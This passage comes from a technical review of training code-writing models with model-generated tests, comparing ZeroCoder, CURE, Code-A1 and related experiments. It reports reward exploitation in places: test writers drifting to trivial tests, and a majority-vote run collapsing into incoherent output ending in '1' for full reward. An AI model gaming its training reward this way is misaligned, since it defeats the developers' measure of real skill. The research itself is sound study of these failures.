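| Test writer compared with the policy | Much stronger | Same starting model | Same starting model, if it was the trained test writer |
| What trained the test writer | Reference tests | Reference solutions | Developers' fixes and official tests |
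| Reference material in the generated-test arm's reward | None described | A solution removes wrong tests | Official tests control the top rewards |
| Reference arm's lead | "Comparable" | 0.6 points | 0.7 points, or 1.7 after revision |

None of the experiments pairs a test writer about as strong as the policy with a reward that uses no reference material. In CURE, the test writer could often identify a correct answer that the policy couldn't find. In UTRL and ExecCritic, a trusted solution or the official tests limited the damage from the test writer's mistakes. These results therefore don't show whether a policy could keep improving when trained on unchecked tests from a model no better than itself.

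UTRL comes closest to measuring how much training the test writer helps the policy, but its arm with GPT-4o's tests differs from the main arm in both the test-writing model and, apparently, the filter. CURE has no arm with tests from the original Qwen3-4B, and ExecCritic doesn't compare policies trained on tests written before and after its test writer was trained. In Code-A1, where a reference solution was available, fixed tests from the untrained test writer recovered 83% of the reference arm's gain. If an untrained test writer does nearly as well in other settings, using reference material to train it may bring little benefit.

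Test writers are trained on reference material so that they can later be used on problems that have none, which requires their skill to carry over. Some evidence suggests it does. UTRL trained its test writer on TACO, but the tests also improved the selection of programs on LiveCodeBench, from 55.4% correct to 59.3% when Qwen3-8B wrote the programs. CURE's training on CodeContests raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's tests on CodeForces problems from 54.1% to 65.8%.

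ExecCritic's results are more uneven across programming languages. Its test writer was trained only on Python repositories. It produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the fix for 62.2% of the Python issues. Without further training, it did so for 66.7% of Rust issues and 58.3% of C++ issues, but only 26.1% of C issues and 2.4% of Java issues. Good results on Python therefore wouldn't justify using the same test writer to reward a policy that repairs Java code.

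A more direct experiment would train the test writer on reference material for half of the training problems. On the other half, it would compare a policy trained on the test writer's unchecked tests with one trained on reference tests. A third policy, trained on tests from the same test writer before its training, would show how much the reference material contributed. Running the experiment with a test writer stronger than the policy, and again with one of equal strength, would show whether CURE's result depends on the difference in strength.

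## Results when the tests come with little or no reference material

A developer with no trusted tests or solutions has to rely on tests from a model that may be no better at programming than the policy. Fan and colleagues studied this with ZeroCoder, which trains one model as both policy and test writer. They tried several ways of using the model's tests and compared each with an oracle arm, which had the reference solutions and tests from APPS. When they did not train the test writer, its tests brought no improvement. Training both roles together recovered between 5% and 84% of the oracle arm's gain, depending on the model and on the rule for choosing which programs to reward.

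### One training step in ZeroCoder

For each problem, the model writes eight programs and then, with a different prompt, eight tests, each of which may contain several assertions. The system runs every program on every test to fill in the passing matrix. A rule called the *selector* then picks a group of programs and tests that are consistent with each other. The programs in the group earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Training alternates between updating the model as a policy and updating it as a test writer.

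To reward the tests, the system draws one program at random from the selected group and treats it as correct. A test earns 1 point if this program passes it. It can earn a bonus if it also fails *mutants*, which are copies of the program with one small change, such as < in place of <=. A mutant that fails the test is said to be killed, and the bonus is the share of mutants killed times a weight that rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training. A test that cannot run loses a point. A trivial test that every program passes earns 1, while a test that the chosen program passes and half of its mutants fail earns 1.5 at first and 1.75 by the end.

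A mutant that fails a test should count only if the chosen program passes that test. Every mutant fails a test with an impossible expected output, so the formula as printed would give such a test up to 1.5 points. The actual code probably avoids this, because before training the 1.5B model's mutation score was only 3%, even though more than 80% of its LiveCodeBench tests were wrong.

When the chosen program is wrong, these rewards reinforce the wrong behaviour. If the program has < where the problem requires <=, one of its mutants may be the correct program, and a test gets a higher reward if that mutant fails it.

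Before training, Fan and colleagues discard every problem whose passing matrix has a rank below 2. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. This filter removes problems on which all the programs get the same results, and problems on which each program passes either every test or none. Between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 APPS problems remain, depending on the model.

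### How the selectors choose programs

The earlier group of eight programs has three correct programs, two that share a misreading, and three with unrelated bugs. Suppose five of the eight tests are correct, but three of those five are too easy to expose the misreading. The other three tests are based on the same misreading.

| Programs | Easy correct tests passed | Demanding correct tests passed | Misread tests passed | Total |
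|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 5 |
| Two that share the misreading | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 6 |
| Three other wrong programs | 1 of 3, each a different test | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 |

No program passes everything, so the all-tests reward gives no signal. The selectors always choose at least one program, but it can be the wrong one:

- *MaxPass* picks the programs that pass the most tests. Here it rewards the misreading, 6 to 5.
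- *CodeT* groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and prefers large groups that pass many tests. If the score is the number of programs times the number of tests, the correct group wins, 15 to 12. If the policy had written the misreading three times and the correct program twice, the misreading would win, 18 to 10.
- *B4* considers different ways of dividing the programs and tests into correct and incorrect, and picks the division that best explains the matrix. It starts from two assumptions, whose strength the experimenter sets. One is that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, which means a low p_00 in the condition behind CURE. The other favours larger groups.

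Fan and colleagues used B4 with two fixed settings, (4,3) and (5,3), and also built a dynamic version that uses ten labelled problems to choose the setting. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems. The system then tries 80 settings of B4 and keeps the one whose chosen programs most often pass the reference tests.

### Final scores

Fan and colleagues trained each model for 150 steps. The two arms without test-writer training used the all-tests reward. In one, the starting model wrote a fixed set of tests in advance. In the other, the model wrote fresh tests at every step but earned nothing for their quality. These are the average coding scores:

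| Arm | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Fixed generated tests | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Fresh tests, test writer not trained | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| Best label-free co-training | 20.2 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| Dynamic B4, ten labelled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Oracle | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

The oracle arm raised the 7B model's score by 8.5 points. The share of that gain recovered was −42% with fixed tests, −21% with fresh tests, 60% with the best label-free co-training, and 88% with ten labelled problems.

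The two negative shares look worse than they are. The average weights six score columns equally, and three of them are APPS difficulty levels, two of which (introductory and competition) have only 60 problems each. With fresh tests, the 7B model solved 5 competition problems instead of 11, so its score there fell from 18.3% to 8.3%. That accounts for nearly all of the 1.8-point drop in the average. The same arm improved from 15.1% to 18.1% on LiveCodeBench. But both arms have results below the untrained score on all three models, so it is fairly safe to conclude that these tests didn't help.

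### Choosing a selector without labels

"Best label-free co-training" means the best of four selectors, and only benchmark scores reveal which one that is. A developer without reference tests would have to choose in advance. The scores and recovered shares for all four are:

| Selector | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPass | 18.8 (22%) | 33.6 (64%) | 35.1 (5%) |
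| CodeT | 20.2 (61%) | 34.6 (84%) | 36.3 (19%) |
| B4 (4,3) | 19.5 (42%) | 34.6 (84%) | 39.8 (60%) |
| B4 (5,3) | 19.0 (28%) | 33.5 (62%) | 36.3 (19%) |

All 12 runs beat the untrained model, which is good evidence that label-free co-training can work, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. On the 7B model, picking a selector at random would recover 26% of the oracle's gain on average.

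Fan and colleagues report one run per setting and no error bars, but their results allow a rough estimate of the noise. They trained each model a second time with each of the four selectors, adding true rewards on the ten labelled problems. Ten problems out of roughly a thousand should make little difference, but the scores changed by about 1 point on average, and eight of the 12 fell. The largest change was for the 7B model's best label-free arm, whose score fell from 39.8 to 37.1. At the lower score, its recovered share would be 28% instead of 60%.

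### What ten labelled problems add

When every selector had the same ten labelled problems, dynamic B4 beat the best fixed selector by 1.4 points on the 1.5B model, 2.0 on Qwen3-4B and 4.8 on the 7B model. Noise of about a point does not easily explain the last difference. Fan and colleagues attribute the advantage to recalibration, because the fixed selectors became less reliable as the model changed. Results were similar with calibration sets of 50 or 100 problems.

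The oracle arm leads dynamic B4 by 0.5 and 1.0 points on two models and trails it by 0.4 on Qwen3-4B, for an average lead of 0.4 points. If the changes between the paired runs are a fair measure of noise, the 90% interval for the average lead is about −0.8 to +1.5 points. The oracle's average gain over the untrained models is 5.7 points, so dynamic B4 probably achieved at least three quarters of that gain. This is a strong result for so few labels, but it no longer applies to developers who have no labels.

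The method needs a lot of computation. A step with the 7B model took 574 seconds on four A100 GPUs, so a full run took about a day. Running programs on tests and mutants took 83% of that time, and recalibration took 2%.

### How much the mutation reward contributes

Fan and colleagues repeated the dynamic B4 runs without the reward for killing mutants. The 7B model's score fell from 42.2 to 35.3, only 0.6 points above the untrained model's. The 1.5B model's score fell by 1.9 points and Qwen3-4B's by 2.5.

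Accuracy alone is a poor target for training a model to write tests. In the best label-free condition, the share of the 7B model's LiveCodeBench tests that were correct fell from 84.4% to 75.2% during training, but the share of mutants they killed rose from 6.2% to 20.1%. On MBPP, accuracy hardly changed, and the share of mutants killed rose from 14.6% to 36.5%.

### Was the strict reward to blame?

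Fan and colleagues suggest that the arms without test-writer training failed because their tests were too weak for an improving policy. Those arms also used a stricter reward, under which one wrong test can cause a correct program to be rejected.

On Qwen3-4B, the reward rule looks like the more important difference. Co-training with B4 (4,3) left the accuracy of this model's tests at 99.4% on LiveCodeBench and about 72% on MBPP, and barely changed the share of mutants they killed. The fixed tests came from the starting model, so they were about as good as the co-trained model's tests. The co-trained policy still scored 5.0 points higher than the policy trained on fixed tests. Better tests can't explain that difference, although the number of tests may explain part of it.

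Co-training may also have stopped the tests from getting worse. In the fresh-test arm, Qwen3-4B's test accuracy fell from 99.4% to 81.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 72.4% to 59.4% on MBPP, because training the model to write code also changed how it wrote tests.

The 7B results favour Fan and colleagues' explanation. Without the mutation reward, almost all of the gain disappeared, even though the selector still worked the same way. An arm that used a selector with an untrained test writer would separate the two causes, but the experiment doesn't include one.

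Other experiments give conflicting results on strict rewards. Li and colleagues found no reliable advantage for the fraction reward, but they had tests they could trust. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that rewards for partial success beat all-or-nothing rewards on three sets of generated tests. About 10% of its tests were still invalid after filtering, so its set-up is closer to ZeroCoder's. Zeng and colleagues showed with AceCoder that fixed generated tests can also work when a stronger model has filtered them.

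### What the oracle arm measures

The oracle arm also trains the model to write tests, using the reference solution in place of the selected program, which makes it a good match for the co-training arms. But no arm trains only the policy on reference tests, which is what most developers with reference tests would do. Such an arm could score lower, because learning to write tests may improve a policy's programs. It could also score higher, because every step would update the policy, whereas co-training uses about half of its steps to train the test writer.

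Fan and colleagues state that the arms without test-writer training used the same sampling settings as ZeroCoder, but they don't say whether those arms or the oracle arm used the same filtered problems. If the arms without test-writer training used all 5,000 problems, some of ZeroCoder's advantage over them comes from the filter. If the oracle arm used the filtered set, the filter may have lowered its performance, because it keeps problems on which the generated tests give varied results, and some of the discarded ones could have been useful with reference tests.

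The reference tests are weak as well. The 2022 paper on AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system, found that most programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, so the oracle arm probably rewarded many wrong programs. APPS also makes up half of the average score. Coming within a point of this oracle is much easier than matching a policy trained on thorough tests.

### Rewarding agreement between programs

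Another label-free method generates only test inputs and rewards programs for agreeing on the outputs. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a reference arm that rewards programs for passing all the public tests, a limited set with trusted outputs. In the label-free method, the policy writes ten inputs for each problem in advance and 16 programs at each step. A program's score is the share of inputs, including the examples in the problem statement, on which it gives the most common output.

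The policy trains on the problem statements of the benchmark that later evaluates it, though never on the hidden tests. These are Qwen3-4B's single-attempt scores, with averages of three runs for LiveCodeBench:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.0% | 25.1% |
| Public tests | 33.5% | 40.1% |
| Agreement, ordinary GRPO | 27.3% | 27.1% |
| Agreement, modified update (ERPO) | 36.6% | 41.6% |

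With ordinary GRPO, the agreement reward achieved 17% of the reference arm's gain on LiveCodeBench and 13% on CodeContests. The standard deviations between the LiveCodeBench training runs were below 0.4 points, so the gap between the two arms there is real. These shares are low, given that public tests are themselves an incomplete reference, and they are consistent with ZeroCoder's weaker label-free results.

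ERPO ignores the half of each group with the highest agreement and trains the policy away from the rest. It also penalizes the policy if its output becomes too random. ERPO scored 3.1 points higher on LiveCodeBench than training on the public tests, but it changes the update rule as well as the reward. Xu, Chen and colleagues didn't train on public tests with the same rule, so the result doesn't show that agreement is the better source of reward.

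They justify the rule by arguing that low agreement is more informative than high agreement. Programs that agreed with the majority on every input were still wrong 44% of the time, and those that agreed on at most half of the inputs were wrong 92% of the time. But about 74% of all the untrained model's programs were wrong. Full agreement therefore raises the odds that a program is correct by a factor of about 3.6, and low agreement lowers them by a factor of about 4, so the two signals are almost equally informative.

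Part of ERPO's gain may come from something other than information about correctness. After training on LiveCodeBench, the policy's score rose by 17 points on CodeContests, more than it rose on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning mode off and scores far higher with it on, so training could have helped by changing how the model works through a problem. A control run that ranked the programs at random and applied the same update would test this.

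### Label-free gains without a matching reference arm

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, got a larger gain from rewarding agreement. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 30.8% to 36.9% on LiveCodeBench problems it had trained on. When a separate run trained on half of the benchmark, the score on the other half rose from 31.6% to as much as 34.5%, with a standard error of about 3 points on each figure. The experiment used the benchmark's own test inputs, so it avoided having to produce them, which is one of the difficulties of generating tests.

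A majority vote among 64 programs from the untrained model scored 41.2%, better than one attempt from the trained model. Training reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 48.9% to 45.0%. Launer and colleagues attribute this to agreement on wrong programs, which training then reinforces. The model seems to have learned to produce its most common answer more often, with little sign that it learned to solve new problems.

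In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model invented simple programming problems with five tests each. The reward for its programs was the share of tests they passed. Its score on 123 Codeforces problems rose from 32.0% to an average of 39.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The model also earned a reward for each problem on which its program passed some of the tests but not all. It can earn this second reward when a correct program fails one wrong test, so the reward can encourage wrong tests.

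There was no format-reward control for the programming task. In the same paper's algebra experiment, a format reward produced about 70% of the gain.

Much stronger models can write accurate tests without a trusted solution. In *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), large reasoning models wrote several solutions to each synthetic problem, and the most common output was used as the expected output. On TACO problems, where the right answers were known, a vote among eight solutions gave the correct output 94.7% of the time. A human audit of 150 synthetic problems found 87.3% accuracy. Reinforcement learning with the fraction reward then raised a 14-billion-parameter policy's LiveCodeBench score from 64.2% to 67.5%. The policy had already learned from the large models' solutions, and Wu and colleagues did not train it from the same starting point with reference tests for comparison.

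In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the nearest comparison for software engineering, a model creates bugs in real repositories and learns to repair them without human-written bug reports or test suites. This method outperformed training on human data on two benchmarks of real software issues. However, the two approaches used different bugs as well as different tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests. The method also starts from code that people wrote, and the original code can serve as a reference solution, which a developer writing new software wouldn't have.

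## Measuring whether the gap widens during training

Most comparisons so far give one score per arm, measured at the end of training. A 2-point gap then may be closing or still growing, and a developer planning a longer run needs to know which.

Suppose the reference arm's score after t steps is 40 + 10(1 − e^(−t/100)), which rises from 40% towards 50%. Generated tests could lower the other arm's score in two ways. They might halve the speed of learning without changing the final score, which is roughly what the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts for random errors. Or they might cut the final gain from 10 points to 6.8 without changing the speed, which is closer to the plateaus that Egashira and colleagues got from systematic errors.

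| Step | Reference arm's score | Gap if learning is slower | Gap if the ceiling is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 47.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 49.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 600 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

A run stopped at step 150 would show the same gap whether the model learns more slowly or has a lower ceiling. By step 600, the gap is half a point with slower learning and more than three points with a lower ceiling.

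### Choosing the checkpoints

To see whether the gap widens or narrows, the experimenter saves both policies at the same training steps, including step 0, and scores every checkpoint on the same held-out tests.

Both runs should continue well past the point where the reward levels off, because faulty tests can have more influence after that. GRPO gets a training signal only from groups with mixed rewards. Suppose 1,000 training problems include 50 whose tests favour wrong programs. Early on, 600 problems give mixed rewards, and the faulty ones make up 8% of them. Later, the policy passes the tests on most problems every time, and only 150 give mixed rewards. If these include all 50 faulty problems, a third of the training signal now comes from faulty tests. Methods that fill every batch with mixed groups, as Tao and colleagues did in ExecCritic, would train on the faulty problems more often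 as the other problems stop giving mixed rewards.

A change in the gap is harder to measure than the gap itself. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the gap at one checkpoint has a standard error of 0.8 points. If the variation at two checkpoints were independent, the change between them would have a standard error of 1.2 points, and a rise from 1 point to 2 could easily be noise. Scores from the same run are usually correlated across checkpoints, so it is better to calculate the change in the gap for each pair of runs that share a seed and then average the changes.

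Reporting only the best checkpoint of each arm would hide any later decline.

### How long the published runs lasted

The four experiments closest to this design all used short runs. In the CURE comparison, Wang and colleagues trained both arms for 150 steps. ZeroCoder's runs also lasted 150 steps, Code-A1's lasted 111 and ExecCritic's lasted 100.

Steps are a poor unit for comparing them, because the batches differ so much:

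| Experiment | Steps | Problems per step | Attempts per problem | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | 111 | 256 | 8 | 227,000 |
| ZeroCoder | 150 | 32 | 8 | 38,000 |
| ExecCritic | 100 | 16 | 8 | 13,000 |

Code-A1 trained for fewer steps than ZeroCoder but made about six times as many attempts. Its 111 steps cover three passes through the training problems. ZeroCoder made three to five passes through its smaller sets, but only about half of its steps updated the model as a policy.

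None of the four papers plots both arms' held-out scores during training. Wang and colleagues plot the accuracy of programs and tests over CURE's main 350-step run, which has no second arm. For the 150-step comparison, they report only the final gains. Tao and colleagues plot the policy's training reward and warn that its rise doesn't establish an improvement on held-out issues.

Jin and colleagues followed two arms over time on a code benchmark, but one arm used the model's confidence as the reward instead of generated tests.

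### Selector drift

ZeroCoder provides the closest evidence about generated tests. Fan and colleagues drew 300 training problems at random and measured, at each checkpoint, the share of programs picked by the selector that failed the official tests. This share fluctuated and sometimes rose during training with fixed selectors, but it stayed lower with the version of B4 that is recalibrated on ten labelled problems before each step.

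Fan and colleagues call the deterioration *selector drift*. Each fixed selector relies on assumptions about the programs and tests. MaxPass, for instance, depends on the tests being reliable enough for the program that passes the most of them to be correct. These assumptions may hold for the starting model but fail as training changes both its programs and its tests.

These figures measure errors in the reward, not the gap between two policies, and the plot has no reference arm. Rad and colleagues showed that a policy can learn a lot from a reward with many errors. The official tests for APPS also accept many wrong programs, so the true error rates were probably higher.

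The share of wrong programs among those rewarded also depends on how good the policy is. If s is the share of the policy's programs that are correct, t the share of correct programs accepted and f the share of wrong programs accepted, then

wrong share of rewarded programs = f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + ts).

If t = 90% and f = 20%, the tests reward 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. When the policy is right 30% of the time, 27% of its programs are correct and rewarded and 14% are wrong and rewarded, so 34% of the rewarded programs are wrong. When the policy is right 60% of the time, 54% of its programs are correct and rewarded and 8% are wrong and rewarded, so the wrong share of rewarded programs falls to 13%.

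If the selector's accuracy doesn't change, the wrong share should fall as the policy improves. A flat wrong share would therefore mean that the selector had become less accurate. For the share to stay at 34% while the policy improves from 30% to 60%, false acceptance would have to rise from 20% to 70%, or true acceptance would have to fall from 90% to 26%. If the wrong share rises while the policy improves, false acceptance has most likely grown, either because the remaining bugs are harder to catch or because the tests have become worse.

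An experimenter can separate these explanations by saving the tests as well as the policy, then running both old and new tests on both old and new programs. If the old tests accept a larger share of the new wrong programs than of the old ones, the remaining bugs are harder to catch. If the new tests accept more of the old wrong programs than the old tests did, the tests have deteriorated.

### Bugs that survive fixed tests

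Fixed tests can become less useful during training even though nothing about them changes. Suppose they accept 90% of correct programs, 80% of programs with a subtle bug and 5% of programs with an obvious one. Training makes correct programs and subtly wrong ones more common, because both usually earn the reward. If these two groups grow in proportion until the obvious bugs are gone, the result is:

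| | Start of training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 30% | 68% |
| Programs with a subtle bug | 14% | 32% |
| Programs with an obvious bug | 56% | 0% |
| All programs rewarded | 41% | 87% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong share of rewarded programs | 34% | 29% |

The policy has improved a lot, and a slightly larger share of the rewarded programs is correct. But the tests now accept correct programs only 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 70 at the start. In GRPO, the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong programs falls from 1.42 to 0.30. In an arm whose tests also accept 90% of correct programs but no wrong ones, this difference would still be about 1.85 at the same accuracy. That arm would keep improving after the first had almost stopped, so the gap would widen.

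Fan and colleagues think that something like this explains the poor results of ZeroCoder's fixed tests, though they didn't measure it directly.

Reference tests can lose their usefulness in the same way. In an example from Code-A1, the program must find all the different triples of numbers in a list that add up to a target. One of the policy's programs could return the same triple twice, but it passed all of the dataset's reference tests and all of the untrained test writer's tests. After training, the test writer produced inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug. The reference tests would have kept rewarding that program. When the test writer improves and the reference tests stay fixed, the gap can close or even turn in favour of the generated tests.

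A test writer can also improve much faster than the policy. On LiveCodeBench, CURE's 350-step run with a 14-billion-parameter model raised the share of the model's tests that were correct from 35.7% to 81.4%, but raised its single-attempt score by only 7 points. The rewards in that run came from reference tests, however, and a test writer trained without them may improve in some ways and get worse in others. After ZeroCoder's label-free training, a 7B model's LiveCodeBench tests caught more deliberately altered programs with all four selectors, but a smaller share of the tests were correct with three of them.

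### Why reward curves are a poor substitute

Comparing the reward curves of the two arms can be misleading because each arm is scored on its own tests. Suppose both policies write correct programs half the time. Tests that accept 90% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones give an average reward of 0.70. Better tests, which accept 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, give only 0.53.

In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a trusted solution and human-written tests to train a 7-billion-parameter test writer against buggy programs, and kept looking for new bugs that its current tests missed. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on its tests and compared the reward curve with the one from an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct test writer. The reward levelled off at about 0.7 with the untrained model's tests, but went higher and kept rising with ATGEN's, which they take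 as evidence of a better learning signal.

The reward in those curves is the average of two scores for following the output format and one for the share of tests passed. The policy soon got full scores for format, so a total of 0.7 means that it passed only about 10% of the tests. Elsewhere in the paper, 26.6% of the untrained model's tests were correct, compared with 74.4% of ATGen's. If those rates also held during this training, even a perfect policy would have averaged only about 0.76 with the untrained model's tests, but about 0.91 with ATGen's. Part of the difference between the curves may therefore come from how many tests were wrong. The final benchmark scores are better evidence for ATGen, since its policy clearly beat the others on problems from APPS and Codeforces. However, the experiment did not include a policy trained on human-written tests.

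Similar rewards during training don't show that generated and golden tests give equivalent learning signals. Wang, Yan and colleagues conclude that they were equivalent in Code-A1, because the policy's reward closely tracked the reward in the golden-test arm. In other runs in the same paper, when they rewarded the test writer only for valid tests, it drifted towards trivial ones, and the policy's reward rose without a matching gain in ability. Adding the Mistake Book, which retests old failures, lowered the policy's pass rate during training but raised its final benchmark score.

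The experimenter could make the curves comparable by running the saved programs from both arms on both sets of tests. If the generated-test arm's score keeps rising on its own tests but levels off on the reference tests, the policy is learning something that only the generated tests reward. Held-out problems are still necessary, because a policy can also memorise solutions to the training problems.

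### A longer run in mathematics

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, made the measurement that the code papers lack, but on mathematics problems. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct answers, and another with a reward for answers that matched the most common of 32 sampled for each problem. Throughout training, they scored both versions on three held-out sets of competition problems.

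The results depended on the training set. On MATH and older problems from the AIME competition, two of the three sets, the two arms improved by similar amounts. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, they improved together at first, but the majority-vote arm peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the arm with correct answers kept improving. CURE and ZeroCoder stopped training at step 150. If this experiment had stopped there too, majority voting would probably have looked as good as having the correct answers.

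The majority-vote arm's reward jumped at about the time its held-out accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1, which earns full reward because all 32 answers agree. The policy's divergence from the starting model also rose sharply when accuracy began to fall, and an experimenter can monitor that divergence without labels.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) partly explains this by proving that, on a single problem, majority-vote rewards push the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. But the collapse on DAPO involved more than the model settling on wrong answers to particular problems. At 16 problems per step, the decline began when the policy had been through only about half of the training set, so it had learned a behaviour that carried over to problems it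 hadn't seen.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with 1% of the DAPO problems as a labelled validation set.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, and saw no collapse in three passes.
- They took the majority answers from the starting model and kept them fixed. Training was then stable, and the policy did about as well as with continually updated answers.

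Later methods try to intervene before a wrong majority takes over, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that their reward still depends on the model's own answers.

Generated tests should be harder to exploit in this way, because a policy can't write one program that passes the tests for every problem if the tests require different outputs. The danger is greater when one model writes both the programs and the tests, because both can become trivial. Keeping the source of the reward fixed may help less than it did in mathematics, since ZeroCoder's fixed tests brought no improvement.

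The early agreement between the two mathematics arms also calls for some caution, because Shao and colleagues improved the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21 points with random rewards. The collapse is less likely to be peculiar to that model, since Shafayat and colleagues also saw it when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on DAPO.

The policy had sampled between 205,000 and 307,000 answers by the time the decline began on DAPO. Code-A1's run was about that long, but its expected outputs came from a reference solution. ZeroCoder's label-free reward is much closer to majority voting because it also depends on agreement among the model's own outputs, but its runs ended after 38,000 programs.

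## Finding errors that the tests and the benchmark both miss

A policy can drift away from writing correct programs without any sign in its reward or usual scores (*hidden drift*). Comparing the generated-test arm with the reference arm on a benchmark catches some of this drift. For example, suppose the generated tests accept programs that crash on empty lists, and the policy learns to ignore that case. If it also ignores empty lists in the benchmark's problems, and the held-out tests include them, the generated-test arm will score below the reference arm.

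The gap stays at zero if the held-out tests also omit empty lists. It also stays at zero if both policies make the error equally often, even if the held-out tests catch it every time, because the gap is the difference between their scores. A small gap therefore means only that the held-out tests catch errors from both policies at similar rates.

### Reference tests reward bugs too

In Code-A1's threeSum problem, which asks for triples of numbers that add up to a target, the policy's faulty program passed all the reference tests because few inputs trigger its bug. The program sorts the list, fixes the smallest number of a triple, and moves two pointers inward from the ends of the remaining list to find the other two. After a match, it moves both pointers one place but, unlike the trusted solution, doesn't skip further copies of the two numbers it has just used. On [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target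 of 0, it finds the outer pair of 1s and then the inner pair, so it returns [−2, 1, 1] twice.

The bug appears only when both numbers have spare copies. If only one does, moving both pointers breaks the match, so the program passes even the reference test that contains two −1s and two 0s. None of the eight reference tests or the untrained test writer's eight tests has spare copies of both numbers, but six of the eight tests that Wang, Yan and colleagues print from the trained test writer do.

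A benchmark would expose the bug only if its tests included such lists. We can't tell from this single case how often reference tests miss bugs in this way.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate for bug repair in real repositories. It audits SWE-Gym, a training set whose reference tests come from the developers' fixes. Two language models looked for errors, and an error counted only if running code reproduced it. To show that a test was too strict, a coding agent had to write a different fix that followed the bug report but failed the test. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. One such test relied on a private method that the bug report never mentions.

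The researchers counted a passing patch as wrong if they found a script that gave the same output on the original code and on the developers' fix, but a different output on the patch. They found such a script for 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches. This rule catches only patches that break something that used to work, so it misses incomplete fixes. Some of its verdicts may also be wrong. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the flagged patches without seeing the verdicts, one judged 10 to be incorrect and the other 12.

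Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Over three seeds, training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Most published gaps between generated and reference tests are smaller than these differences. Generated tests that perform as well as unaudited reference tests could therefore still fall short of audited ones.

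In another arm, they added 493 tests that caught about a quarter of the known wrong patches, but held-out scores showed no detectable difference. Rewarding those patches may have done little harm, or the benchmark may have been unable to detect an improvement. SWE-bench's tests also come from developers' fixes, and the paper cites a study in which stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified.

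### When one model writes the code and the tests

Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that a model can repeat one misreading in its program and its tests without trying to exploit the tests. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent avoids the same misreading, which it could pick up by looking at the first agent's code, for instance.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much seeing a faulty program affects a model's ability to write tests that catch the fault. Five models wrote programs for three Python benchmarks. For each problem, the researchers kept the wrong program that failed the fewest reference tests, unless it failed more than half of them. They then asked the same model for tests both in a conversation that contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer and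 in a fresh conversation that contained only the problem. A test suite caught the fault if the faulty program failed a test that the reference solution passed.

Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests from the fresh conversation caught 25%. Tests from the fresh conversation did better for all five models, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Models that could see the code still did worse when asked to reason step by step or to check their tests afterwards.

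The tests from fresh conversations probably caught more faults because their expected outputs were more often correct. Both kinds of suite ran about 95% to 99% of the programs' lines, and in many cases the tests from fresh conversations triggered the faulty behaviour less often than the others did.

Later papers cite the 25% of faults caught as the figure for independently written tests, but the same model wrote those tests, just without seeing the code. The researchers also chose faults that were hard to catch, so neither percentage applies to bugs in general. The practical lesson for training is to hide the policy's program from the test writer unless a trusted solution supplies the expected outputs, as in Code-A1.

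Tests from a different company's model are not automatically better. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small web services. Tests by the model that built the services caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and tests by the same model in a fresh conversation caught 95.4%. Tests by another provider's model, also in a fresh conversation, caught 85.1%. However, they compared only one pair of models, and every program the builder wrote was correct, so the study measures how complete the tests were and provides little evidence about misreadings shared by the builder and the tester.

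### Training on a shared misreading

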